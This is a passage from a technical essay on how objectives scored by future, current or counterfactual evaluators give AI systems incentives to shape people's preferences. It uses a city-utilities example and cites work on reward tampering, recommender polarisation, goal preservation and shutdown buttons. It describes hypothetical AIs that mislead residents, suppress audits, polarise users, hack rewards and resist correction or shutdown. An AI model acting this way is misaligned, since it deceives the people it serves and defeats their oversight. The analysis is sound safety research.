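H is the planning horizon, the number of steps the AI takes into account. With real-time reward, the person judges each step from their cognitive state at that step. With final reward, the person judges every step from their cognitive state at the end, including the steps that shaped that state. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks come close to using real-time reward, and that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons of finished answers resembles final reward.

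The example of Bob, who rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 until it converts him and at +100 afterwards, shows the difference. Being left alone earns 10 from the original Bob and −100 from the converted one, who returns to his original state if the exposure stops. Under real-time reward, the totals are:

| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
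| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Only the first exposure earns −100, because by the next step Bob wants more. With three or more steps, the AI does best by making him a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. Under final reward, the AI has an incentive to tamper even with a single step. Bob judges the exposure after it has changed him, so it earns 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

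The single-round city example works like final reward, since the AI shapes the residents and they then judge the year in which it shaped them. Suppose instead that residents judge each year in the state they were in when it began, and that a free campaign has a lasting effect. The AI would score −0.260 if it dismissed the engineers in the first year, so it waits. In the first year it keeps them and campaigns, which scores −0.040, and an auditor who counted engineers and petitions that year would find nothing unusual. In the second year it dismisses them and scores +0.055. Its total is 0.015, compared with −0.080 for two years of good behaviour.

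### How far ahead the AI plans

A longer horizon gives an AI more time to recover the cost of changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for problems with a finite number of states and actions and exactly two cognitive states, which we can call unshaped and shaped. The person starts unshaped. One action, in a state the AI can reach, shapes them permanently, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. If, for some ε above zero, a policy exists for which

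$$\bar r(\text{after shaping})\;-\;\max\,\bar r(\text{never shaping})\;>\;\varepsilon$$

then every optimal policy shapes the person once the horizon is long enough. The AI bears the cost of getting there once but collects the advantage at every later step. Bob falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when the exposure stops.

The city fits these conditions if we take each year's expected score as the reward and assume that the campaign works permanently. The advantage is 0.055 − (−0.040) = 0.095 a year, so an AI with a long enough horizon would campaign despite any finite one-time deduction from its reward. With a deduction of 0.20, which deterred it in the single-round case, campaigning first and closing later gives a total of −0.130 over three years, slightly worse than the −0.120 for leaving things alone. Over four years it gives −0.075, compared with −0.160. If residents forgot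 the campaign every year, the AI would have to repeat it, and a yearly deduction above 0.095 would deter it again.

The theorem uses Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive, which differs from that of a control incentive. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes their cognitive states develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. This includes accidental side effects, which a control incentive excludes. In the single-round example with a campaign cost of 0.20, the AI has a control incentive but no incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because its best policy is not to influence people.

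The length of the horizon also determines which kinds of influence an AI can carry out. An agent that trains on episodes of one month cannot learn a manipulation that takes a year. These two effects favour short horizons, but influence can also reduce later reward, which only an agent with a longer horizon takes into account. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait brings a recommender more reward now than ordinary news, but its misleading headlines leave the reader disillusioned and less rewarding to serve later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a reader who still trusts it, while one that keeps looking further ahead chooses news. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. In a problem with a fixed end, though, even a far-sighted recommender would serve clickbait at the last step, when it has no later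 reward to lose. The city's AI might become less honest in the final months of its contract for the same reason.

These effects can combine so that lengthening the horizon first encourages influence and then discourages it. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and no longer optimal from sixteen onwards. In another, it is optimal only when the horizon is odd. They think long alternations are unlikely in practice, but a system may have several kinds of influence available at once, so an operator who lengthens the horizon to stop clickbait could make it optimal for the system to get users addicted.

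Cutting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't solve the problem. It produces the clickbait, and under final reward one step is enough for the AI to convert Bob. It may also be hard to tell whether a system has a one-step horizon. A recommender might choose one video at a time, but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user will watch during the rest of the session. Its operators deploy it, collect data, retrain the predictor and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, which is a standard way to solve a long-horizon problem. With sufficiently accurate predictions, the recommender ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose. They add that accurate predictions are hard to obtain, that users change, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their choices. Still, the council would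 learn little from an assurance that its AI plans only a month ahead if the AI chose each month's action by its predicted effect on ten years of petitions.

### What kind of evaluators the AI would produce

An AI that benefits from changing its evaluators also has to choose how to change them. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that is told to satisfy human preferences and can alter them, for instance with drugs or extreme propaganda. It would have an incentive to give people whichever values it could most easily score highly on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises earlier work on recommender systems in similar terms, saying that they acquire an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

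Armstrong points out that the choice of values can depend on an arbitrary scale. Suppose the city's AI can score 10 if residents care only about low bills, and 1 if they care only about the health of the river. It would prefer residents who care about bills. Multiplying every river score by 20 would not change how the AI served residents whose values were known and fixed. But an AI that can choose their values would now prefer residents who care about the river, because it could score 20 with them and only 10 with the others.

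Armstrong considered using this sensitivity to detect manipulation but noticed a gap. The AI could produce "yes-men" who agree to whatever it suggests, rather than fanatics for a particular value, and it might do so whatever the scale. A score based on refused petitions makes yes-men especially attractive, because residents who love the river but have given up on petitioning are as good for the AI's score as residents who think the river is fine.

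The AI could change what people want without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person wants a high score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Every soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has more chances to enjoy themselves. A robot partner that maximises real-time reward may block the plates until the person switches to onions. Similarly, the city's AI could keep the public enquiry office slow until residents got used to the app.

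*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) provides some evidence that a learning system can find such strategies. Its causal influence diagram has a path from recommendations through a user's hidden opinions to later engagement. The recommender observes only behaviour such as clicks, so it cannot distinguish someone who reads about student politics out of interest from someone whose friends are in the photographs. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender of political content on simulated users with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-term value of each action. It consistently learned to polarise users early, so that later recommendations matching their new views succeeded more reliably. An AI that cannot observe residents' opinions directly might therefore still learn to change them. The simulation is small, and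 its users were designed to reproduce a known cause of opinion change, so it is better evidence about the learner than about real audiences.

The AI may even choose an action that every possible evaluator considers wasteful. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy can change the reward function it can expect to learn. In one example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. The mother will say banker, which gives a reward of 10 to a child who wants to be a banker. The father will say doctor, which gives a reward of only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child asks the mother, and would still ask her if doing so lost 1 point of reward under either reward function, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet both reward functions would then rate asking the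 father more highly. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its possible reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward by all of them in this way.

The running example already contains such a sacrifice. If the campaign takes 0.05 off the score, the AI closes the way back and campaigns, scoring 0.005. With unshaped residents as judges, adding the campaign to closing the way back lowers the score from −0.260 to −0.310. With shaped residents, it lowers the score from 0.055 to 0.005. The AI still campaigns because the campaign also determines whether the judges are shaped or unshaped residents.

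An agent can also rig the process by refusing to ask. Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid where they could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. In one version, both parents would have chosen doctor if asked, but an agent that asked neither counted each career as half its goal. It collected the money and credited itself with 4.9, though it earned −0.1 by the doctor's standard. The city's AI might likewise find reasons to postpone a public hearing if it expected the residents to ask for their water company back.

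### Do later evaluators know better?

Later evaluators have the advantage of experience. Carroll and colleagues motivate final reward by noting that people generally refine their wants and judgements over time. Residents who have lived with the AI's water supply for ten years know things about it that nobody could have known at the handover. If the council ignored them, it would lose much of what it hoped to learn by keeping its options open.

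To add this learning to the running example, suppose that honest experience of the service lowers the chance of a demand from 0.40 to 0.20, while the campaign still lowers it to 0.05. Keeping the way back and leaving people alone now scores −0.020. Closing it and campaigning still scores 0.055 − k, so the AI does this if k is below 0.075, down from 0.095. Experience weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the score is the same whether people drop a demand for good reasons or because of lies.

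If honest experience lowered the chance of a demand to 0.10, the AI would close the city's way back without tampering with anyone, because closing it scores 0.010 and keeping it scores −0.010. A free campaign would add another 0.045, so the AI would have a reason to mislead even these contented residents.

A later opinion isn't always better informed, either. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her fast food. She has learned what it is like to eat it without guilt, but she hasn't learned anything that shows her original worries were mistaken.

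A defender of real-time reward could accept even Bob's conversion, arguing that his later scores of +100, if correct, outweigh one score of −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up scores from different times assumes that Bob's two selves use the same scale. The original Bob could reverse the result by lowering his −100 far enough, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, with no obvious place to stop.

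They also give a case in which an AI maximising real-time reward acts against a preference the person holds both before and after being influenced. Before the influence, the person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Afterwards, the person gives 25 and 20, so the preference for being left alone is still 5 points. The AI nevertheless influences the person at every step except the last, because the changed person scores both options higher. The later evaluator has found no reason to favour the influence and would tell the AI to stop.

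The council might still want later residents to judge, but with limits on how much the AI can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total change in a person's preferences and its speed, measured against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. In the running example, we can measure change by how far the chance of a demand falls from its baseline of 0.40. The AI gains by closing the way back only if that chance falls below 0.125, so it would keep the engineers under any total limit below 0.275. If a campaign had no downside for the AI, it would still lower the chance as far as the limit allowed. With a speed limit of 0.05 a year and no total limit, the AI would only have to wait until the sixth year to close the way back.

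## Scoring by today's evaluators: what current-reward objectives fix and what they break

An AI that gains by changing its judges would lose its reason to do so if only the judges it started with counted. A current-reward objective scores all future outcomes by the evaluators as they are when the AI chooses. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a single subscript changes:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

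Here k is the time of the choice, not the cost of a campaign as in the running example. The left-hand side is the future-reward objective, and the right-hand side scores every future state with the reward function in force at time k. The city's AI would still have to predict what the utilities will be like in ten years, but it would rate the predicted outcome by the opinions residents hold today. Those opinions came before its choice, so it cannot change them.

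Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own program, including the part that computes their reward. Such an agent could give itself the maximum reward for doing nothing. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent simulate the future and rate it with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function to give everything the maximum reward, because its current function gives a low rating to a future in which no useful work gets done.

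### Three agents in one grid

In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a faulty rule that rewards only rocks. A standard agent changes the rule so that it rewards both. An agent with a current-reward objective would gain nothing by flipping the diamond tile, because it rates the whole plan by its current rule, which values diamonds at −1.

However, the agent chooses again at every step, using the rule in force at that step. It might push rocks into the goal area, walk past the user, who corrects the rule, and then push the same rocks out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistent (TI) behaviour and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

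A TI-considering agent predicts that its later choices will follow whatever rule is in force by then. It plans backwards, working out what it would do at the last step under each possible rule, then what it should do at the step before, and so on to the present. An agent that values rocks can therefore foresee that meeting the user would turn it into a diamond collector, which is bad by its current standard, so it walks around the user. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that agents would protect their goals so that their future actions keep serving those goals.

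A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will carry out the whole plan under its current rule. It takes the first step of the best plan, then plans again with whatever rule it has at that point. Because it doesn't expect its own choices to change, it has no reason to avoid the user.

| Agent | What it does about the rule | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
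| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the two tiles | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user, leaves the two tiles alone | Diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent does what the designers want, but partly because the user is in its path. It has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would collect rocks.

In the TI-considering agent's diagram, a path leads from its first action through the later rule to its reward:

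$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

The agent's current action affects its next rule, which affects its next action and so the state that follows. The original rule then scores that state. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, because that agent plans its second action using the first rule.

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to rule out other paths. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must be uninformative, meaning that knowing it would not help someone who already knows the current state and action to predict the next state. It must also be state-based, meaning the reward for a state does not depend on which reward function is in force when that state occurs.

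Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (their Claim 2). A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided that the function is private and state-based (Claim 3). A TI-considering agent therefore protects the reward function from accidents but may also resist changes by the user, which a TI-ignoring agent allows. The better choice depends on whether the designers fear accidents or that resistance more.

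### Today's residents as judges

In the running example, a current-reward objective fixes the chance that residents demand a reversal at its value for today's residents. That chance is 0.40 if they are wary of the handover and 0.05 if they are content with it, and the best action depends on which they are.

| Action | Score if residents are wary today | Score if residents are content today |
|---|---|---|
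| Keep the way back | −0.040 | −0.005 |
| Close the way back | −0.260 | +0.055 |

A campaign doesn't change any of these figures, but its cost is subtracted from the score. In the wary city, the AI keeps the engineers and gains nothing by misleading anyone, which is what the council wanted. If the campaign were free and the objective used future reward, the same AI would mislead the residents and dismiss the engineers.

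In the content city, closing the way back scores 0.060 higher than keeping it, so the AI dismisses the engineers. It does this without lying or tampering, but the mandate has still failed, because the council wanted a way back in case people changed their minds, and the objective gives no weight to their later opinions. The content city may also be the more typical one. Councils presumably hand over their utilities when the idea is popular, so the opinions that the objective holds fixed could be unusually favourable.

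A fairly small chance that residents will change their minds is enough to justify keeping the engineers. Suppose residents who are content today will become wary with probability p. The expected chance of a demand is then 0.05 + 0.35p. Keeping the way back is better when this exceeds 0.125, so when p is above about 0.21. The current-reward AI closes the way back even if p is 0.9.

A defender of the objective could reply that today's residents may value being able to reverse the handover even if they don't expect to do so, as people value fire insurance. If the score included this value, the AI would keep the engineers whenever it exceeded 0.060. This is a fair reply, but it requires a different measure, because asking residents whether they want to reverse the handover doesn't reveal how much they value being able to.

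The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If wary residents later become content, a current-reward AI that still uses their old opinions keeps paying for engineers nobody wants any more. The council can dismiss these engineers at any time, whereas training new ones may take years.

### An AI that foresees new judges

So far the AI has made one choice. If it chooses again next year, and next year's residents set the standard for that choice, a TI-considering AI has a reason to influence who those residents will be.

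Suppose that today's residents are content, but that a notice period prevents the AI from dismissing the engineers until next year. If the AI leaves the residents alone, there is a 0.5 chance that they will be wary by then, perhaps because a dry summer has shown them how little the city knows about its own pumps. Next year's AI will keep the engineers if the residents are wary and dismiss them if they are content. Today's standard scores these outcomes at −0.005 and +0.055. A reassuring campaign that kept everyone content would have this effect on the expected score for next year:

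$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no campaign:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.055 + 0.5 \times (-0.005) = 0.025\\
\text{campaign:}\quad & 0.055
\end{aligned}$$

The TI-considering AI therefore runs the campaign if the penalty for running it is less than 0.030. The campaign's only benefit is that it keeps the AI's own later actions on the course that today's judges prefer. It doesn't raise those judges' rating of any given outcome. A TI-ignoring AI has no reason to run the campaign. It plans as if it will dismiss the engineers next year whatever people think by then, so it expects 0.055 with or without the campaign.

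The same reasoning can lead the AI to keep people worried. Suppose that today's residents are wary, and that a year of good service has a 0.5 chance of making them content. If they became content, next year's AI would dismiss the engineers, which scores −0.260 by today's standard, compared with −0.040 for keeping them. By preventing the change of mind, the AI would raise its expected score from −0.150 to −0.040. It would give up as much as 0.110 of its score to do so, nearly four times as much as in the content city. It could publicise every burst pipe or suppress a favourable audit. The council would see plenty of petitions and a full set of engineers, and might conclude that its mandate was working.

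Omohundro's argument also applies to reward functions that aren't in people's heads. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve that goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. On this view, a shutdown is an extreme change of goal, and changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and replacing it with another agent.

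### People act on what they want

Claims 2 and 3 both assume privacy. A program that computes rewards can run on a server and affect only the agent's choices. But residents vote, sue and refuse to pay their bills, so their preferences affect the city without passing through the AI.

Suppose today's residents like the handover, valuing its continuation at 1 and its reversal at 0. If the AI leaves them alone, there is a 0.30 chance that they will change their minds and take the utilities back. Shaping them cuts this chance to 0.05. By today's standard, leaving them alone is worth 0.70 and shaping them is worth 0.95, so the AI gains 0.25 by shaping them, even though the residents it shapes will never score it. The causal path from shaping to reward runs through the residents' actions, and it also exists for TI-ignoring agents.

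This problem did not show up in the running example because the score there counts how often today's residents would make a demand and have it refused, and does not depend on what later residents do. If the score instead rewards continuation, as above, the value of shaping is the reduction in the chance of a demand multiplied by the chance that the city honours it. With the running example's probabilities, this is 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 if the way back is open and 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 if it is closed. Under the future-reward objective, these two figures were reversed, and protecting the way back also gave residents some protection. Here, the better the way back works, the more the AI gains by making people stop wanting it.

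This is hard to avoid, because having a way back means that residents can use their preferences to change who runs the plants. If those preferences were private in Everitt and colleagues' sense, residents could not reverse anything. The council could remove the gain by giving reversal the same value as continuation, much as Soares and colleagues balanced the payoffs of their shutdown button. But then the AI would no longer be using the standard of today's residents, who prefer continuation.

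Carroll and colleagues give an example in which acting on preferences makes it worthwhile to change them. They use the name "initial reward" for an objective that scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

A man called Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By his initial standard, this scores −1. An AI that maximises initial reward makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three units. He then drinks two, which scores 0 by his initial standard. By his new standard, the same day scores −5, because he still misses his target and is now worried about it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the story is rather implausible, but public health campaigns that exaggerate a risk to get people to take moderate care have the same structure.

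An AI can also have a reason to stop people changing. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, players come to enjoy whichever job they do. One player might so far enjoy only delivering plates of soup. On the way back from the far side of the kitchen, this player could easily carry an onion to the pot, which would raise the team's score. A robot that maximises initial reward may block the player, because carrying one onion would give the player a taste for handling onions, and the player would then choose to deliver fewer plates.

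The assumption that the reward function is uninformative also fits people badly. An AI may want the information in petitions, such as which districts would resist a higher tariff. A TI-considering AI might spread a rumour about a tariff rise just to see who protests. Everitt and colleagues mention the general problem that an agent may modify the reward function because the user's reaction reveals something useful. TI-ignoring agents avoid this problem because they plan as if they would never observe later reward functions.

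People's standards are also not always state-based, because people care about what they and others will think in future. Parents who believe in public water may want their children to believe in it, which gives an AI that serves the parents' standard a reason to influence the children. But standards that aren't state-based can also protect people. Residents may strongly object to being misled, even into an opinion they would later be happy with. If their standard penalizes misleading them, a dishonest campaign lowers the AI's score. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot express such preferences directly, and they suggest extending it so that people can rate the change from one reward function to another.

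### Replacing people with a frozen model

Everitt and colleagues' agent can apply its current reward function to any future it simulates, because the function is a program that accepts any input. Nobody can query residents this way, because an AI that plans ten years ahead may compare thousands of possible versions of the city, and no panel could judge them all or even imagine most of them. In practice, someone would have to build a model of today's residents, freeze it and use its outputs instead.

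The social media system that is rewarded for predicted clicks uses a model of this kind. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model on how many clicks each post would get if it appeared on its own, so that the effect of earlier posts stays out of the prediction. The council could likewise ask residents about separate changes, such as a new tariff or a smaller standby crew, before the AI has any contact with those residents. This would miss how changes combine, since residents might accept losing either the engineers or the city's own software, but not both.

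A frozen model will also contain errors, and an AI that searches hard for high scores is likely to find them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It turns current-reward optimisation into a training method in which the learner keeps a model of the rewards it has seen and an estimate of long-term value. When an experience brings a reward the model did not predict, the learner makes two copies of itself and trains one with the experience and the other without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies with its current model and value estimate, which stay fixed during the comparison. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

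Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks where the reward could be exploited. The method did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the reward's flaws. A simpler version, which dropped the comparison and froze the reward model after early training, matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks but failed where the reward model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the reward model came to predict far more reward than any behaviour could earn, while real performance collapsed.

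In one test, Opryshko and colleagues used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes each rock count for +10. Their method preserved the learner's preference for diamonds, but only because the learner had already acquired it by practising in a grid without the switch. Everitt and colleagues' agent starts with a preference for rocks, and the TI-considering version fails because it preserves that preference. When Opryshko and colleagues left out the initial practice in another grid, their method did no better than an ordinary learner. They warn that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

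In the city, a small error could decide whether the engineers stay. Suppose today's residents have a 0.15 chance of demanding reversal. Keeping the way back then scores −0.015 and closing it scores −0.035. If the frozen model puts the chance at 0.10, keeping appears to score −0.010 and closing +0.010, so the AI closes the way back. An error of five percentage points would not be unusual in an opinion survey. Residents can answer this question today, and the model would probably do worse on questions about a city that nobody has lived in.

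### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Even a perfect model of today's residents would tie the AI to their current opinions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until exposure converts him. If Bob is unconverted at the start, an AI that maximises initial reward leaves him alone, which seems right. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI exposes him to more conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers, it converts him again, because only his initial opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", applying to one person a term from writers who worry that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place.

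This result is consistent with Claim 3. The AI exposes Bob to conspiracy theories because exposure scores highly by his initial standard, and his reconversion is a side effect. It would do the same if exposure had no influence on him. So there is no control incentive on his opinions, but every optimal policy still changes them, which is enough for an incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense. An AI may therefore change people even after its reason to influence them is removed.

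Scoring by initial opinions can also drive people away from those opinions. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximises initial reward motivates him to become a poet and then to remain one, although he now scores each further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that such examples can be made arbitrarily bad, because the initial score doesn't limit how miserable the person may later become.

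Some readers may feel that Derek's ambition deserves more respect than this, since he knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway. People do sometimes ask friends to hold them to a plan, and Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. But Derek had never lived as a poet when he formed his ambition, and the experience has taught him something his earlier self could not take into account.

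A city can make the same mistake. Its residents might vote enthusiastically for utilities with no human staff, then find after two years that they can't bear arguing with a machine about a leaking pipe. An AI that scores outcomes by the original vote would treat their complaints as irrelevant, so it would have had no reason to preserve the option of bringing back human staff, which the residents would now need.

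The usual way of building AI systems from human feedback can have this effect without anyone choosing it. Designers often train a reward model first and then train the system to maximise the reward it predicts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can be interpreted as maximising initial reward. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

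### Updating the judges

The council could try to prevent lock-in by replacing the frozen model every year with a new one. Everitt and colleagues' objective already allows for this, since k moves forward each time the agent chooses. Carroll and colleagues work out what happens if the AI makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the person's cognitive state at that step. They note that this is essentially the same as TI-ignoring current-reward optimisation. Applied to their examples, it gives the following behaviour:

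| Person | What the AI does at first | What it does once the person has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Derek | Urges him to become a poet | Stops urging him |
| Reader of clickbait | Serves clickbait | Serves news to the disillusioned reader |
| Bob | Leaves him alone | Exposes the converted Bob to more conspiracy theories |
| Diana, who is tired | Leaves her on the sofa | Nudges the energetic Diana to exercise |

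Updating the judges releases Derek, who dislikes what has happened to him and says so, but not Bob if something has already converted him, because he asks for more each time. Carroll and colleagues write that someone who is locked in may express the same preference again. Yearly updates would therefore help residents who regret the handover, but not those whom a misleading campaign has persuaded to be glad of it.

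The method also acts too late if the AI does something irreversible between updates. Suppose that today's residents are content and the AI dismisses the engineers this year. Next year the residents are wary. By their standard, having the engineers would be worth 0.220 a year, but rebuilding the team might reduce the reward by 1. An AI that looks four years ahead would gain only 0.88 from having the team back, so it would not rebuild it, while one that looks five years ahead would gain 1.10 and would. The residents may therefore be unable to get the engineers back, even though the AI respects their new opinions.

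More frequent updates would reduce this delay, but they might miss a gradual drift. Opryshko and colleagues tested a version of their method that compared the learner's behaviour before and after each training update, without first training the two copies for longer. It did not reliably prevent the learner from exploiting the reward. By the time the learner's behaviour changed, its reward model and value estimate already favoured the exploit. A council that compared this month's residents with last month's might have a similar difficulty, because each small shift would look acceptable to people who had already changed almost as much.

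It also matters whether the AI plans for the updates. A TI-ignoring AI would not try to influence them, at least if people's preferences were private and state-based, but a TI-considering AI would have an incentive to make each new survey find the same opinions as the last. Designers may not have made this choice deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning method that values each action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, may naturally produce TI-ignoring ones. But using Q-learning would not protect anyone if the rewards still came from later evaluators. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, for example, used Q-learning and still polarised its users.

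Hudson proposes a way to make an agent foresee an update and still accept it. Hudson notes that Carroll and colleagues address a different problem, since they ask whose preferences should count rather than how to make an agent allow changes at all. In Hudson's example, an AI heads for a target along a path that crosses a tile which may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the AI to refuse a request, it detours to press the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back to the tile to trigger a request.

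Hudson's solution gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, and then pays it as if it had refused, whether or not it does:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Here a is an action, with i = 1 if the agent accepts updates while taking it and i = 0 if it refuses them. Q\_G is the long-term value of the action under the original goal G, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward immediately and ignores later rewards. Pressing the button now wastes time, since refusing would protect the original goal just as well without any loss. Accepting doesn't reduce the agent's reward either, because Q\_G is calculated as if the agent had refused. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request on the way.

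In the city with the notice period, the campaign was worth 0.030 because it stopped next year's AI from changing course. If the AI could refuse the update without losing reward, next year would be worth 0.055 by today's standard with or without the campaign. Rewarded in Hudson's way, the AI would accept the update and would not give up any reward to run a campaign. It would be indifferent to a campaign that didn't reduce its reward, and Hudson warns that ways of preventing updates need to reduce the agent's reward at least a little. The method also covers only updates that arrive through a designated channel, so it would not help with residents who get their utilities back through a court.

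Even then, Hudson's reward scores each action as if today's goal would last. Without the notice period, an AI whose residents are content would dismiss the engineers in the first year, and in the second year it would willingly accept an instruction to value them.

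## Scoring by the evaluators people would otherwise have become

A current-reward objective doesn't account for what people may think later, and a future-reward objective gives the AI a reason to shape those later opinions. A counterfactual-evaluator objective is meant to avoid both problems. The AI has to plan for people changing their minds, but it gets no credit for changing them. To achieve this, researchers have proposed treating requests as evidence about a fixed standard, predicting what people would have thought if the AI had behaved in some harmless way, and leaving out of the score any effect that passes through people's opinions.

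### Requests as evidence

Everitt and colleagues describe "direct learning" agents, which try to maximise the reward function that users intend, Θ\*. The agent cannot observe Θ\*, so it infers Θ\* from what users say and do. In the diagram, arrows run from Θ\* to the users' data and to every reward, but no arrow runs from the data to a reward. The city's AI would therefore treat petitions as evidence of what people want, and would gain nothing by losing them.

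In Claim 4, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about Θ\*. They assume that the data, like the reward functions in Claim 2, are private and uninformative, and that rewards don't depend on the data. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that knows it can trust the user's correction goes to the user as soon as possible. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would ignore that source.

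This protection depends on the likelihood, which is the agent's model of how a given standard produces data. Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.5 to residents' underlying standard favouring a way back. It expects a busy year for petitions with probability 0.8 if the standard favours one and 0.2 if not. After a quiet year, it lowers its probability that the standard favours a way back to 0.2. But if a campaign has silenced residents equally, whatever their standard, a quiet year is no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5. An AI whose likelihood leaves out campaigns would still lower it to 0.2. This AI wouldn't plan a campaign for this purpose, because campaigns make no difference in its model, but it could still be misled by the side effects of its own publicity or by somebody else's propaganda.

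The AI never observes Θ\* or the rewards that depend on it, so it can't learn the right likelihood from experience, and designers have to supply one. They might assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data that an agent has tampered with.

There may also be no fixed standard to infer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people construct their preferences when asked, rather than consult a stable internal ranking. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Whether residents "really" want a way back may likewise have no answer until someone words the question. A direct learning agent would also have to treat every sincere change of mind as new evidence about an unchanging standard.

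### The residents the AI would have left alone

Another construction lets the standard move but takes it from a world in which the agent behaved differently. Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual agent maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\,\tilde\Theta_t)$$

Here S\_t is the actual state of the world, and Θ̃\_t is the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed policy, π^safe. The designers choose this policy to have as little influence on Θ̃ as possible.

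The corresponding diagram is a twin network with two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under π^safe. Each reward has arrows from the actual state and the counterfactual reward function. The agent's actual action has no path to the counterfactual copy, so the agent can't improve its score by changing who judges it. If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5).

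In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose the agent has learned how the user corrects the rule, and that π^safe is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can then predict that the rule would have rewarded diamonds, so it collects them. Unlike the agent that ignores time-inconsistency, it doesn't have to bump into the user on the way. Designers also don't have to write a likelihood by hand, provided that users respond to events the same way in both worlds and the agent can learn those responses.

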